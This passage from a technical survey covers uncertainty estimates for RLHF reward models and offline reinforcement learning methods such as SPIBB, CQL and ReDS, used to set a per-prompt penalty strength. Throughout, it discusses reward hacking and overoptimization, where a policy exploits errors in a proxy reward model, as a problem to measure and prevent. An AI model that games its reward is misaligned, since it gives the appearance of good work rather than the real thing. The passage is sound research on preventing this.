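Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual responses, which holds in the limit of plentiful data. In that limit, the quantiles match the spread of ratings, so the interval stays wide wherever raters disagree, no matter how many ratings there are. Its width is therefore a good measure of disagreement but a poor guide to how much evidence supports a score.

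### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train K reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The average of their scores is the reward r̂(x, y), and the standard deviation is the uncertainty u(x, y). The scores should be similar where the data are enough to determine the reward, and can differ elsewhere.

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and computation of the reward model by K. *RewardUQ* covers three cheaper versions:

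- Twenty small networks, or heads, each with two layers of 128 units, read the output of one shared language model.
- Eight low-rank adapters (LoRA) each add a small trainable correction to the weights of a frozen model. Every adapter has to process each response separately, so scoring still costs about eight times as much.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single DPO-trained model's last layer, here 20 times per response, and records how much the reward implied by the model varies.

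The versions with heads and adapters use two extra loss terms. One keeps each ensemble member close to its own random starting point, so that the members stay different. The other pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. This addresses the problem, noted in the previous section, that members' scores can differ by an arbitrary constant that has no effect on the policy.

Small ensembles give noisy variance estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%. If two prompts have the same true variance and the members' scores are normally distributed, the two estimates will differ by more than a factor of six about one time in ten. With 20 members, the factor is about two. An anchor strength proportional to a five-member variance would therefore vary a lot between prompts even when the true variance is the same.

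Ensemble members may also be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters and found their disagreement an unsatisfactory measure of uncertainty. It rose quickly over the first 50 nats of divergence from the reference policy, then barely separated good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. So they added a training term that favors adapters that point in different directions, based on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the adapters' stacked matrices. With this term, the uncertainty rose gradually throughout training. The ensemble's trained parameters equaled only 1.25% of the number in its 7-billion-parameter base model. It correctly predicted 72.0% of held-out preferences, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single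 fully trained model.

Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors between 0.485 and 0.515 for these models, several times as large as those in other work. They rescaled the scores before measuring the error, and their printed formula for the predicted preference has a reversed sign, so these values are weak evidence about calibration.

### Estimates from the last layer

Most reward models end in a linear layer. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the score is θᵀz for some learned weights θ. A Bayesian last layer keeps the embeddings fixed and estimates how uncertain θ is. Starting from a normal prior with precision λ, the approximate variance of a score is

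u(x, y)² = zᵀ H⁻¹ z, where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · (z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, z₊ and z₋ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the model's predicted preference.

This is close to the effective count used in the shrinkage formula. Suppose n comparisons involve responses that differ by one unit in the same direction, and raters split about evenly. Then H is about n/4 in that direction and the variance is about 4/n, the same value as in the previous section. The comparisons can involve different prompts, as long as the embeddings of each pair of responses differ in the same way.

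Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which would need recomputing whenever θ changes. The variance in the example then falls to 1/n, a quarter of what it should be. For comparisons that 95% of raters decide the same way, the variance is about 21 times too small. The simplified version may still rank prompts correctly, but a developer should rescale the variance on held-out data before using it to set β(x).

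Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar estimate in their method AdvPO:

u(x, y) = b · √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where M = λI + Σ z zᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the comparison data, and b sets the confidence level. The theorem behind the estimate assumes an infinitely wide network. The estimate works with any trained reward model and takes very little compute. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, z has 4,096 entries, so each response takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 7 billion for every token the model processes.

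M counts responses, while H counts contrasts between them. Suppose the two answers in every comparison are either both formal or both casual, so raters never say which style they prefer. H correctly contains no evidence about formality, but in M it appears thoroughly covered. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate would therefore be low for a policy that turns casual answers into formal ones, even though the comparisons give no evidence about whether raters prefer that change.

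Even so, the estimate did well in a test with a known gold reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy and a proxy reward model, each with 7 billion parameters, against a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded samples every ten steps. The estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened, on both dialogue and summarization datasets. They also measured the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the 7-billion-parameter one. On summarization, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even when five such models were used.

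Both formulas depend on the response only through its embedding, so if the language model gives an unfamiliar response nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

### Checking whether the data contain similar text

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure coverage more directly. Their reward model keeps its original language-modeling output, and learns to predict both the score and the next token of the responses in the comparison data. The predicted token distribution, μ(token | context), describes how the training responses are written. A token has support if its probability under μ is above zero, and a response has support if all of its tokens do. A language model gives every token some probability, so a practical version needs a higher cut-off. Because one model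 produces both outputs, the method adds negligible computation, and accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

To test the idea, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that policies produced during training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the responses had support, but on 58.10%, not far above chance, when they didn't.

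If the predicted reward gaps were about equally large in the two groups, these percentages would imply that true gaps are 0.28 times as large in the unsupported group. Under the calibration rule in the previous section, β should then be about 3.5 times as high there. But unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had learned to exploit the proxy, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from this exploitation rather than from missing data.

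Support also differs from evidence about a reward, because a phrase may appear in thousands of training responses without any comparison having tested whether it made an answer better. On an unfamiliar prompt, there may be no supported response at all, a case Dai and colleagues leave to future work.

### Lowering the reward

Some researchers use these estimators to choose which responses to have labeled next. Those who want to prevent overoptimization often lower the reward of responses with uncertain scores. The best-known early work is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by Coste and colleagues, which, as Hahami and colleagues recount, used ensembles of three to ten models and three rules for combining their scores:

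- Mean: use the average score.
- Worst case: use the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: use the average minus c times the variance, where the developer chooses c.

For example, suppose four of five models give response A a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give response B a score of 1.5. A has an average of 2 and a variance of 5. The mean rule ranks A higher. The worst-case rule ranks B higher, as does the uncertainty-weighted rule if c is above 0.1.

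Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for best-of-n sampling and PPO, but found that ensemble members can share errors. If every member overrates the same kind of response, even the lowest score is too high. They also found that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. They got more variety by using different random seeds in pretraining, which takes much more compute than varying the seed in fine-tuning.

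Later work tried to reduce the computation needed for the estimates or make the ensemble members more diverse. On a summarization task, Zhai and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of their diverse adapters' scores from the reward. Policies trained on the ensemble's mean score alone overoptimized significantly. Subtracting the standard deviation eliminated the decline in gold reward across four seeds, though the proxy reward ended lower. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can discourage good responses that are slightly unusual.

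Dai and colleagues got a less encouraging result from ensembles. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy still overoptimized with ensembles of four under both pessimistic rules. Their own method gives any unsupported token the lowest possible estimated future value and leaves other tokens' estimates unchanged. With this method, proxy and gold reward rose together for all three proxy models. It also avoided overoptimization at divergences where performance had already begun to decline under an ordinary KL penalty. So the region where the reward model was accurate didn't match any fixed distance from the reference policy, and this mismatch is one of the premises of an evidence-weighted penalty.

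The two studies used different models and measures of diversity, so they don't directly contradict each other. But both relied on a gold reward model instead of people, and a proxy and a gold model may share errors that people would notice.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences, then had GPT-4 and human labelers compare responses. The table shows the first-named method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

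| Comparison | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty vs. PPO | 6.5 | 20 |
| Last-layer penalty vs. three-model ensemble penalty | 8.5 | 38 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference answers | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO vs. last-layer penalty | 11.5 | 37 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference answers | 6 | 57 |

The last-layer penalty subtracts u(x, y) from the reward of each response. AdvPO instead finds the single set of weights θ, within a confidence region, that minimizes the policy's average advantage over a set of acceptable reference answers. The total deduction is b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of the reference answers.

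Much of AdvPO's lead on summarization comes from the reference answers, since giving them to PPO as well cuts the margin from 57 points to 16. AdvPO also can't provide a weight for each prompt. If the policy moves one unit in some direction on one prompt and one unit in the opposite direction on another, g is zero, and AdvPO deducts nothing from either. Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes it less pessimistic than a penalty on each response, but it also lets errors on different prompts cancel.

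Pan and colleagues apply their intervals to GRPO, which scores a group of responses to one prompt and standardizes the rewards within the group. In their example, a verbose answer to a request for a brief tip gets a spurious score of 20. That raises the group average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 gets a weight of −0.15 while the verbose one gets 1.66. Their method splits the variance within the group into signal and noise, then reduces the weight of responses with wide intervals, much like the shrinkage in the previous section. They report less reward hacking and better responses than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

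None of these experiments tests a varying β. As the previous section explained, subtracting the same uncertainty from every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The gains must therefore come mostly from distinguishing reliable from unreliable responses to the same prompt. An estimator could do that well and still be poor at comparing prompts.

### One formula for the three rules

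Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that the three rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases of a single formula. Suppose that the reward of a response has a distribution p with mean μ and variance σ². An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but must pay β times the KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

r̃ = min over Q: { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

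The second step is the identity for the best achievable value of the RLHF objective, with the signs reversed. If p is normal, the expectation has a simple form and the result is

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with c = 1/(2β), so the developer doesn't have to choose c separately. As β grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the mean, while r̃ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero.

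The formula is hard to use as it stands because even tiny differences in variance would have very large effects on the policy. At β = 0.05, a typical value in RLHF, it subtracts ten times the variance. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the variances across reward heads ranged from 3 to 14, so the deduction would be between 30 and 140 points. If two responses have the same mean and variances of 0.1 and 0.2, their effective rewards differ by 1, and the optimal policy changes the odds between them by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Yet a five-member ensemble could easily produce both estimates when the true variance is 0.15 for both responses.

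The normal approximation also fails at small β. The table uses an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a score of 2 and two give −2.

| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.64 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −27.2 |

No member scores the response below −2, so the last two values in the right-hand column make no sense as estimates of its reward. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and is biased when there are few members. They also note that the adversary's β need not equal the anchor strength. Setting the two separately avoids the extreme deductions, but the developer must again choose a free coefficient.

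The mathematics does not require pessimism. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper treats exp(r/β) as a likelihood and averages it over p, which gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should use μ alone, as the previous section showed. The choice between penalizing uncertainty, rewarding it and ignoring it depends on how much the developer fears a wrong reward.

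### How well calibrated are the estimates?

*RewardUQ* compares the head ensemble, the LoRA ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian last layer under the same conditions. The reward models were trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the final test was the benchmark RewardBench. Some started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods were run only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of their computational demands.

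The comparison uses two measures of calibration. The first is the standard expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates. The second counts an error only when the actual rate falls outside the upper and lower bounds on the predicted preference. Across configurations, the first typically stayed below 0.10 and the second below 0.04. One exception was the head ensemble on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where the second rose sharply.

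These are good results, but they don't establish that the uncertainty is informative. Bounds of 0% and 100% on every comparison would never be wrong. To reward useful confidence, *RewardUQ* also sorts predictions by whether the two responses' reward intervals overlap. If they don't, the model is confident. The ranking score is

share confident and correct / (a + 0.2·(1 − a)) − share confident and wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2·a)

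where a is the overall accuracy.

The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the heads, which rely on fixed embeddings, did much better on models already trained on preferences. On general models, LoRA and dropout did better, since they also adjust the weights that produce the embeddings. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the authors attribute to overconfidence.

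However, the ranking score can be higher for a model that is confident about everything than for one whose uncertainty is clearly informative. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones scores 0.37. The same model would score 0.40 if it were confident on every prediction. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence about which estimator would set β(x) best.

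A larger limitation is that RewardBench contains a fixed set of responses. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so its results don't show how reliable the estimates remain once training starts pushing a policy toward responses with high scores.

### From uncertainty about responses to a weight for each prompt

Every estimator above produces a number for each response, but β(x) requires one for each prompt. Averaging the variance over several responses can be badly misleading. Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. The variance of each response's score is 8, even though both models give the same gap of 1 and only the gap affects the policy.

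A better procedure is to draw a few responses from the reference policy and subtract each model's average score for the prompt from that model's scores. The variance across models, averaged over the responses, then estimates σ² in the formula β(x) = β·(1 + σ²/τ²). This estimate is zero in the example. For a Bayesian last layer, the same correction is to subtract the prompt's average embedding from z before applying the formula with H.

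| Estimator | Extra cost of scoring | Use as a weight for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, or quantiles | Almost none | Poor, since it mixes in disagreement among raters |
| Full or LoRA ensemble | One pass per member | Usable after centering, but noisy with few members |
| Many small heads | Small | Usable after centering, with good embeddings |
| Bayesian last layer | Very small | Usable after rescaling, and closest to a count of comparisons |
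| AdvPO's last-layer estimate | Very small | Usable for ranking, but can overstate the evidence |
| Support in the training text | Very small | Useful as a warning about unfamiliar text |

On present evidence, a Bayesian last layer on a model already trained on preferences is the best place to start, because it adds little computation and works directly with contrasts between responses. Twenty or more centered heads are a reasonable alternative. An embedding may not capture what is unfamiliar about a response, so a separate check of support could raise β on prompts where even the reference policy's responses look unlike the training data.

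The weights also need testing on held-out comparisons, preferably between responses from partly trained policies. If the true preference rates at a given predicted gap are no closer to 50% on prompts with a high estimated σ² than on prompts with a low one, the estimates don't measure the quantity needed to set β(x).

### Confident, shared mistakes

Estimates based on disagreement between ensemble members miss the errors that the members share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. The variance across the ensemble is then only about 0.1. With τ² = 1, the shrinkage formula would raise β by 10%, whereas the full error variance would double it. Taking the lowest of five scores doesn't help much, since it lowers the reward by only about 0.37 on average.

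Some shared errors come from extrapolation, as when every ensemble member gives higher and higher scores as answers get longer. Dai and colleagues say ensembles fail outside the data because of this kind of consistent overestimation. A measure of support may detect these errors when disagreement between members does not, because the text itself becomes unusual.

Measures of data coverage cannot detect an error in the comparisons themselves. If labelers consistently preferred a confident tone to an accurate warning in 10,000 comparisons of medical answers, all the reward models would learn that preference and agree with each other. The Bayesian last layer would have plenty of contrasts to draw on, and the confident phrases would have full support in the training text. More labels from the same people would make every estimate more certain without correcting the error.

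An evidence-weighted penalty could do more harm than a uniform one in this case, because it would be weakest where the mistaken evidence is most plentiful. The shrinkage formula keeps the anchor strength at or above β, whereas weighting the penalty by the variance can bring it close to zero. To find such an error, a developer needs judgments from outside the original labeling process, such as doctors' reviews of a sample of the policy's answers.

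## What offline reinforcement learning found

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and can't try new actions. For example, a hospital might want to use its records to improve its treatment rules without experimenting on patients. RLHF has a similar problem, because the comparisons used to train the reward model are usually fixed, while the policy learns to produce responses that nobody has compared. Offline reinforcement learning researchers asked years ago whether a policy should stay closer to past behavior where there is little data.

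Offline reinforcement learning datasets list states, actions, rewards and next states. For a language model, a state is a context and an action is a token or a whole response. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behavior policy. The obvious method estimates every reward and transition from the dataset, then computes the best policy for this estimated environment. This fails when the behavior policy tried an action only once or twice and the results happened to be good, because the estimates then make that action look reliably good.

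### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple remedy, SPIBB. It starts from the behavior policy, which they call the baseline, and changes it only where the dataset has enough samples:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N occurrences as uncertain.
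3. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability it has under the baseline.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one state with 100 recorded visits and a threshold of N = 20. The last two columns are for variants explained below.

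| Action | Times tried | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-only variant | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| C | 15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Action D looks best, but it was tried only five times, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 5%. SPIBB also has to keep C at 15%, although C looks bad. The lower-only variant can reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, so it can drop C. This variant has no proven guarantee, but it usually did better than the original in the experiments.

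Copying the reference policy's probabilities works because, when decisions don't affect one another, an error in an action's estimated value can exaggerate the new policy's improvement only if that policy changes the action's probability.

### The guarantee and its price

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of the new policy is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4·V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − estimated gain

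S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. To find the threshold before training, set the estimated gain to zero and solve for N. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give the result:

N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)

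A small problem might have 10 states, 4 actions, one-step decisions (γ = 0) and rewards up to 1. If the developer accepts a loss of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, then 32/0.1² is 3,200, the logarithm is about 14.3, and N is about 46,000 samples per state-action pair. With γ = 0.95 and the same V_max, N would be about 18 million.

An older guarantee, for a policy that may change everywhere, has a constant of 8 instead of 32. In this problem it requires only about 11,400 samples per state-action pair, but for all 40 pairs. If the baseline takes some action once in a thousand visits to a state, the dataset must contain about 11 million visits to that state. SPIBB requires more samples per pair, but only for the actions whose probabilities it changes.

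In practice, people use smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues tuned N, mostly trying values below about 20. At N = 10, the square-root term in the small problem is 6.8, but the worst possible loss is 2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The case for SPIBB at realistic thresholds therefore rests on experiments.

### From a cutoff to an error budget

A cutoff treats 19 samples and 21 samples as completely different. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In every state x, the policy must satisfy

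Σ over actions a: e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − baseline(a|x)| ≤ ε

where e(x, a) = √((2/N(x, a)) · log(2·S·A/δ)) bounds the error in the action's estimated value, in units of V_max, and N(x, a) is its count. Moving probability to or from an action uses up budget in proportion to e. A hundred times fewer samples make the move ten times as expensive.

The last column of the table uses a budget of 0.5, with S, A and δ from the small problem. The errors are 0.54 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.99 for C and 1.72 for D. A fast approximate algorithm moves probability from the worst action, C, to B, which offers the most improvement per unit of error (0.5/0.70 = 0.71, compared with 0.7/1.72 = 0.41 for D). Moving all of C's 15% uses 0.25 of the 0.5, and the remainder is enough to move another 20 percentage points from A to B.

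If the new policy is also at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the estimated values of the baseline's actions, its true loss is at most ε·V_max/(1 − γ), with probability 1 − δ. Nadjahi and colleagues prove another bound without this condition, but it assumes that errors don't grow too much from one state to the next, an assumption that Wienhöft and colleagues note rarely holds. The soft version reduces to SPIBB when e is infinite below the threshold and ε/2 above it.

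The budget closely resembles a rule from the section on deriving β(x), which capped the false-gain bound σ(x)·√(2·KL(x)) at the same value for every prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in probability sum to at most √(2·KL(x)). So if all actions in a state have the same error e(x), keeping e(x)·√(2·KL(x)) below ε also keeps the policy within budget. This allows a divergence of up to ε²/(2·e(x)²), which is proportional to the number of samples. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.42 nats at 50 samples per action and 0.04 nats at 5.

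Nadjahi and colleagues contrast this with TRPO and PPO, whose limits on policy change don't depend on the number of samples. They argue that on a fixed dataset, a limit measured from the baseline is too conservative. If the limit is measured from the latest policy instead, repeated updates end up at the same policy as training with no limit.

### What happened in the experiments

In their simplest test, Laroche and colleagues had an agent walk from one corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite corner. The agent moved in its chosen direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average score across all runs and across the worst 1%.

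Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. The lower-only variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs. The original version was almost as safe, with slight losses at low thresholds on the smallest datasets.

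One pessimistic method chose the policy with the best worst-case outcome among all plausible environments. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. Another subtracted a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. At a penalty weight of 0.002 it behaved like ordinary training. At 0.003 it matched the best average score but still had disastrous runs on small datasets, and at 0.004 it too ignored the goal. A method that limited how the policy could differ from the baseline was much less sensitive to its setting.

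SPIBB's benefit depended on the quality of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues varied its quality in random environments with 50 states. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behavior to the optimum, ordinary training performed better and was safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way there, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs. Reference models are usually competent, so RLHF is closer to the second case, at least on familiar prompts.

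The soft version had better average and worst-case results than SPIBB in Nadjahi and colleagues' own random environments. It did slightly worse than the baseline only in the hardest case, where the baseline was strong and there were fewer than 20 recorded trajectories.

Both papers also tested a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so no state occurs twice. They replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which a recorded sample with the same action adds 1 − d, where d is the distance between the two states, or nothing if d is above 1. Three such samples at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 count as 1.3 samples. With 10,000 recorded steps, an ordinary deep Q-network averaged 0.22, well below the baseline, and its worst 10% of runs scored −1, the lowest possible. At their best settings, SPIBB and the soft version did better in their worst 10% of runs than the baseline did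 on average. The soft version was again the better of the two, and less sensitive to its setting. This experiment is the most relevant to language models, where exact counts are equally useless. But a helicopter's state has only a few coordinates, and physical distance is a sensible measure of similarity between them.

Everything so far assumes a known baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates it from the frequency of each action in the data. The paper's theorem adds an error term that shrinks as the total number of trajectories grows. In the small problem, about 27,000 one-step trajectories in total would keep the extra loss below 0.1, but the failure probability would rise from 5% to 10%. In the paper's experiments, the estimated baseline did almost as well as the true one. RLHF doesn't need to estimate the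 reference policy, because the training program can compute its probabilities exactly. Estimation could help when the comparisons contain responses from other, unknown sources.

### Getting by with less data

Most of the logarithm in the threshold formula comes from 2^S, which allows for any action leading to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues removed this term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the agent lands in state 1, then, if it doesn't, whether it lands in state 2, and so on. The algorithm stays the same, but the logarithm becomes log(8·S²·A²/δ), which barely grows with the number of states.

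In the small problem, this lowers the threshold from 46,000 to about 40,000, and a more exact calculation based on the beta distribution lowers it to about 28,000. The reduction is larger in a problem with 100 states, γ = 0.95 and a failure probability of 10%. There, the threshold falls from about 100 million to 21 million and then to 16 million, which, as Wienhöft and colleagues say, is still infeasible.

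Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, made much more progress by pooling samples. For example, in a frozen lake environment, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the developer knows this, the counts from all squares can be combined to estimate that chance. Engelen and colleagues also removed actions that can't be optimal under any values of the unknown probabilities, because even their best case is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently.

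Each technique cut the data needed by a factor of up to 100 in some environments, but neither helped in all. The worst runs sometimes got worse because a wrong pooled estimate affects many states at once. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 samples reduced this problem in rock-paper-scissors and kept the data savings.

SPIBB falls back on the baseline where data are scarce, which is a weakness if the baseline is unsafe there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by using the dataset to compute a range for every transition probability. The method then blocks any action that, in the worst case within those ranges, gives the agent too low a chance of reaching its target without entering a dangerous state. It also blocks these actions in the baseline and moves their probability to the permitted ones.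 With small datasets, this improved both the average and the worst runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the block did better than the average run without it at every dataset size. However, someone has to specify which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible.

### Where one coefficient fails

Deep offline methods usually keep a neural network policy near the behavior policy π_b with a penalty, much as RLHF does. They maximize

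estimated return − β · D(π, π_b)(s), averaged over states s

where D is some divergence and β is the same in every state. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, argue that a single β works badly when recorded behavior is much more varied in some states than in others. At a red light, almost all drivers stop. When merging onto a highway, some drivers do it well and many hesitate or cut in dangerously. A policy should imitate the drivers closely at the light and choose among their behaviors at the merge.

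One popular method with a uniform penalty is conservative Q-learning (CQL). It lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises those of actions in the dataset. After one update, the value of an action is the usual estimate minus

β · (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

Averaged over the policy's own actions, this is β·(C_s(π) − 1), where C_s is the coverage coefficient in state s. So CQL in effect applies the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues recommend for language models, with the same β everywhere.

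Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze of wide rooms and narrow hallways. The recorded agent visits all parts of the maze equally often. In the hallways, it always moves toward the goal. In the rooms, 80% of its moves go the wrong way, which does no immediate harm because there's space. If the right direction accounts for 5% of the recorded moves in a room, always choosing it incurs a penalty of log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, at every step. With a strong penalty, CQL copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms. With a weak penalty, it ran into the hallway walls. CQL did not reach the goal at any penalty strength they tried, whereas their own method succeeded 80% of the time.

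To measure how uneven a problem is, they define differential concentrability:

C_diff = average over s₁, s₂ of (√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²

Here D(s) is the divergence from the behavior policy in state s, μ(s) is the share of the dataset recorded in that state, and s₁ and s₂ are independent draws from the states that the learned policy visits. Suppose two states have equal shares of the data and of the policy's visits. If the divergence is 1 in both, C_diff is 0. If it is 0 in one and 2 in the other, the average divergence is still 1, but C_diff is 2. Unequal data also raise C_diff, to about 2.2 if the divergence is 1 in both states but the data are split 90/10.

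The theorem bounds the best improvement that any single β can offer at a given level of safety. The possible loss includes a term proportional to √C_diff, which is offset by the penalty, β times the average divergence. A more uneven problem therefore needs a larger β to meet the same safety limit, but a larger β also reduces the possible improvement over the behavior policy. At a high enough C_diff, no single β can give a policy that is both safe and much better than the behavior policy. The theorem relies on an upper bound on the loss, so a particular policy might be safe without meeting the condition.

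### Loosening the constraint where behavior is diverse

The proposed method, ReDS, changes the distribution from which the penalty is computed instead of setting a β for each state. CQL lowers the values of actions drawn from the learned policy π, whereas ReDS draws half of these actions from π and half from another distribution, ρ. To get ρ, it trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, with much more weight on those that have poor estimated values, so the actions drawn from ρ are common in the data but bad.

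Consider a room where the data contain a bad move 80% of the time and a good move 20% of the time, while the current policy chooses the good move 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. CQL lowers the good move's value by 3β and raises the bad move's by 0.75β, which shifts the difference between them by 3.75β in favor of the bad move. Under ReDS, the shift is only 1.43β if ρ is proportional to π_b/π, as in the theory behind the method.

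Now suppose 99% of recorded moves in a hallway are the same, and a policy splits its moves evenly between that move and a rare alternative. The swing against the rare move is 49.5β under CQL and 24.7β under ReDS. ReDS weakens the penalty in both the hallway and the room, but a developer can double β to restore it in the hallway. The swing in the room is then 2.9β, in terms of the original β, compared with 3.75β under CQL. In this example, ReDS loosens the penalty in the room only modestly relative to the hallway, but the difference could matter more over many updates.

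The experiments used datasets that Singh and colleagues built to be uneven. In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal. The noisy datasets have more random behavior in some regions than in others, and the biased ones favor certain routes in certain regions. Unevenness in the table is the standard deviation of D(s) across states, and it isn't comparable between mazes and robot arms.

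| Task | Unevenness | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, sorting (easy) | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, sorting (hard) | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped most where the data were most uneven, and it made little difference or did slightly worse elsewhere. It also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with data from policies that disagreed in some states. Each maze result comes from only three training runs, and for every method the researchers picked the best checkpoint by testing it in the environment, which a real offline project couldn't do.

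ReDS was not clearly needed on D4RL, the standard benchmark for offline learning. The unevenness of D4RL's maze datasets is about 2. On six of the benchmark's walking and running tasks, CQL scored 523.5 in total and ReDS 550.3, which Singh and colleagues describe as similar. The policies that generated these datasets had about the same amount of randomness in every state. This may explain why uniform penalties have looked good enough in published comparisons. Results on such even data don't show whether uniform penalties are good enough for RLHF, because that depends on how uneven RLHF data are.

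### Learning a coefficient for each state

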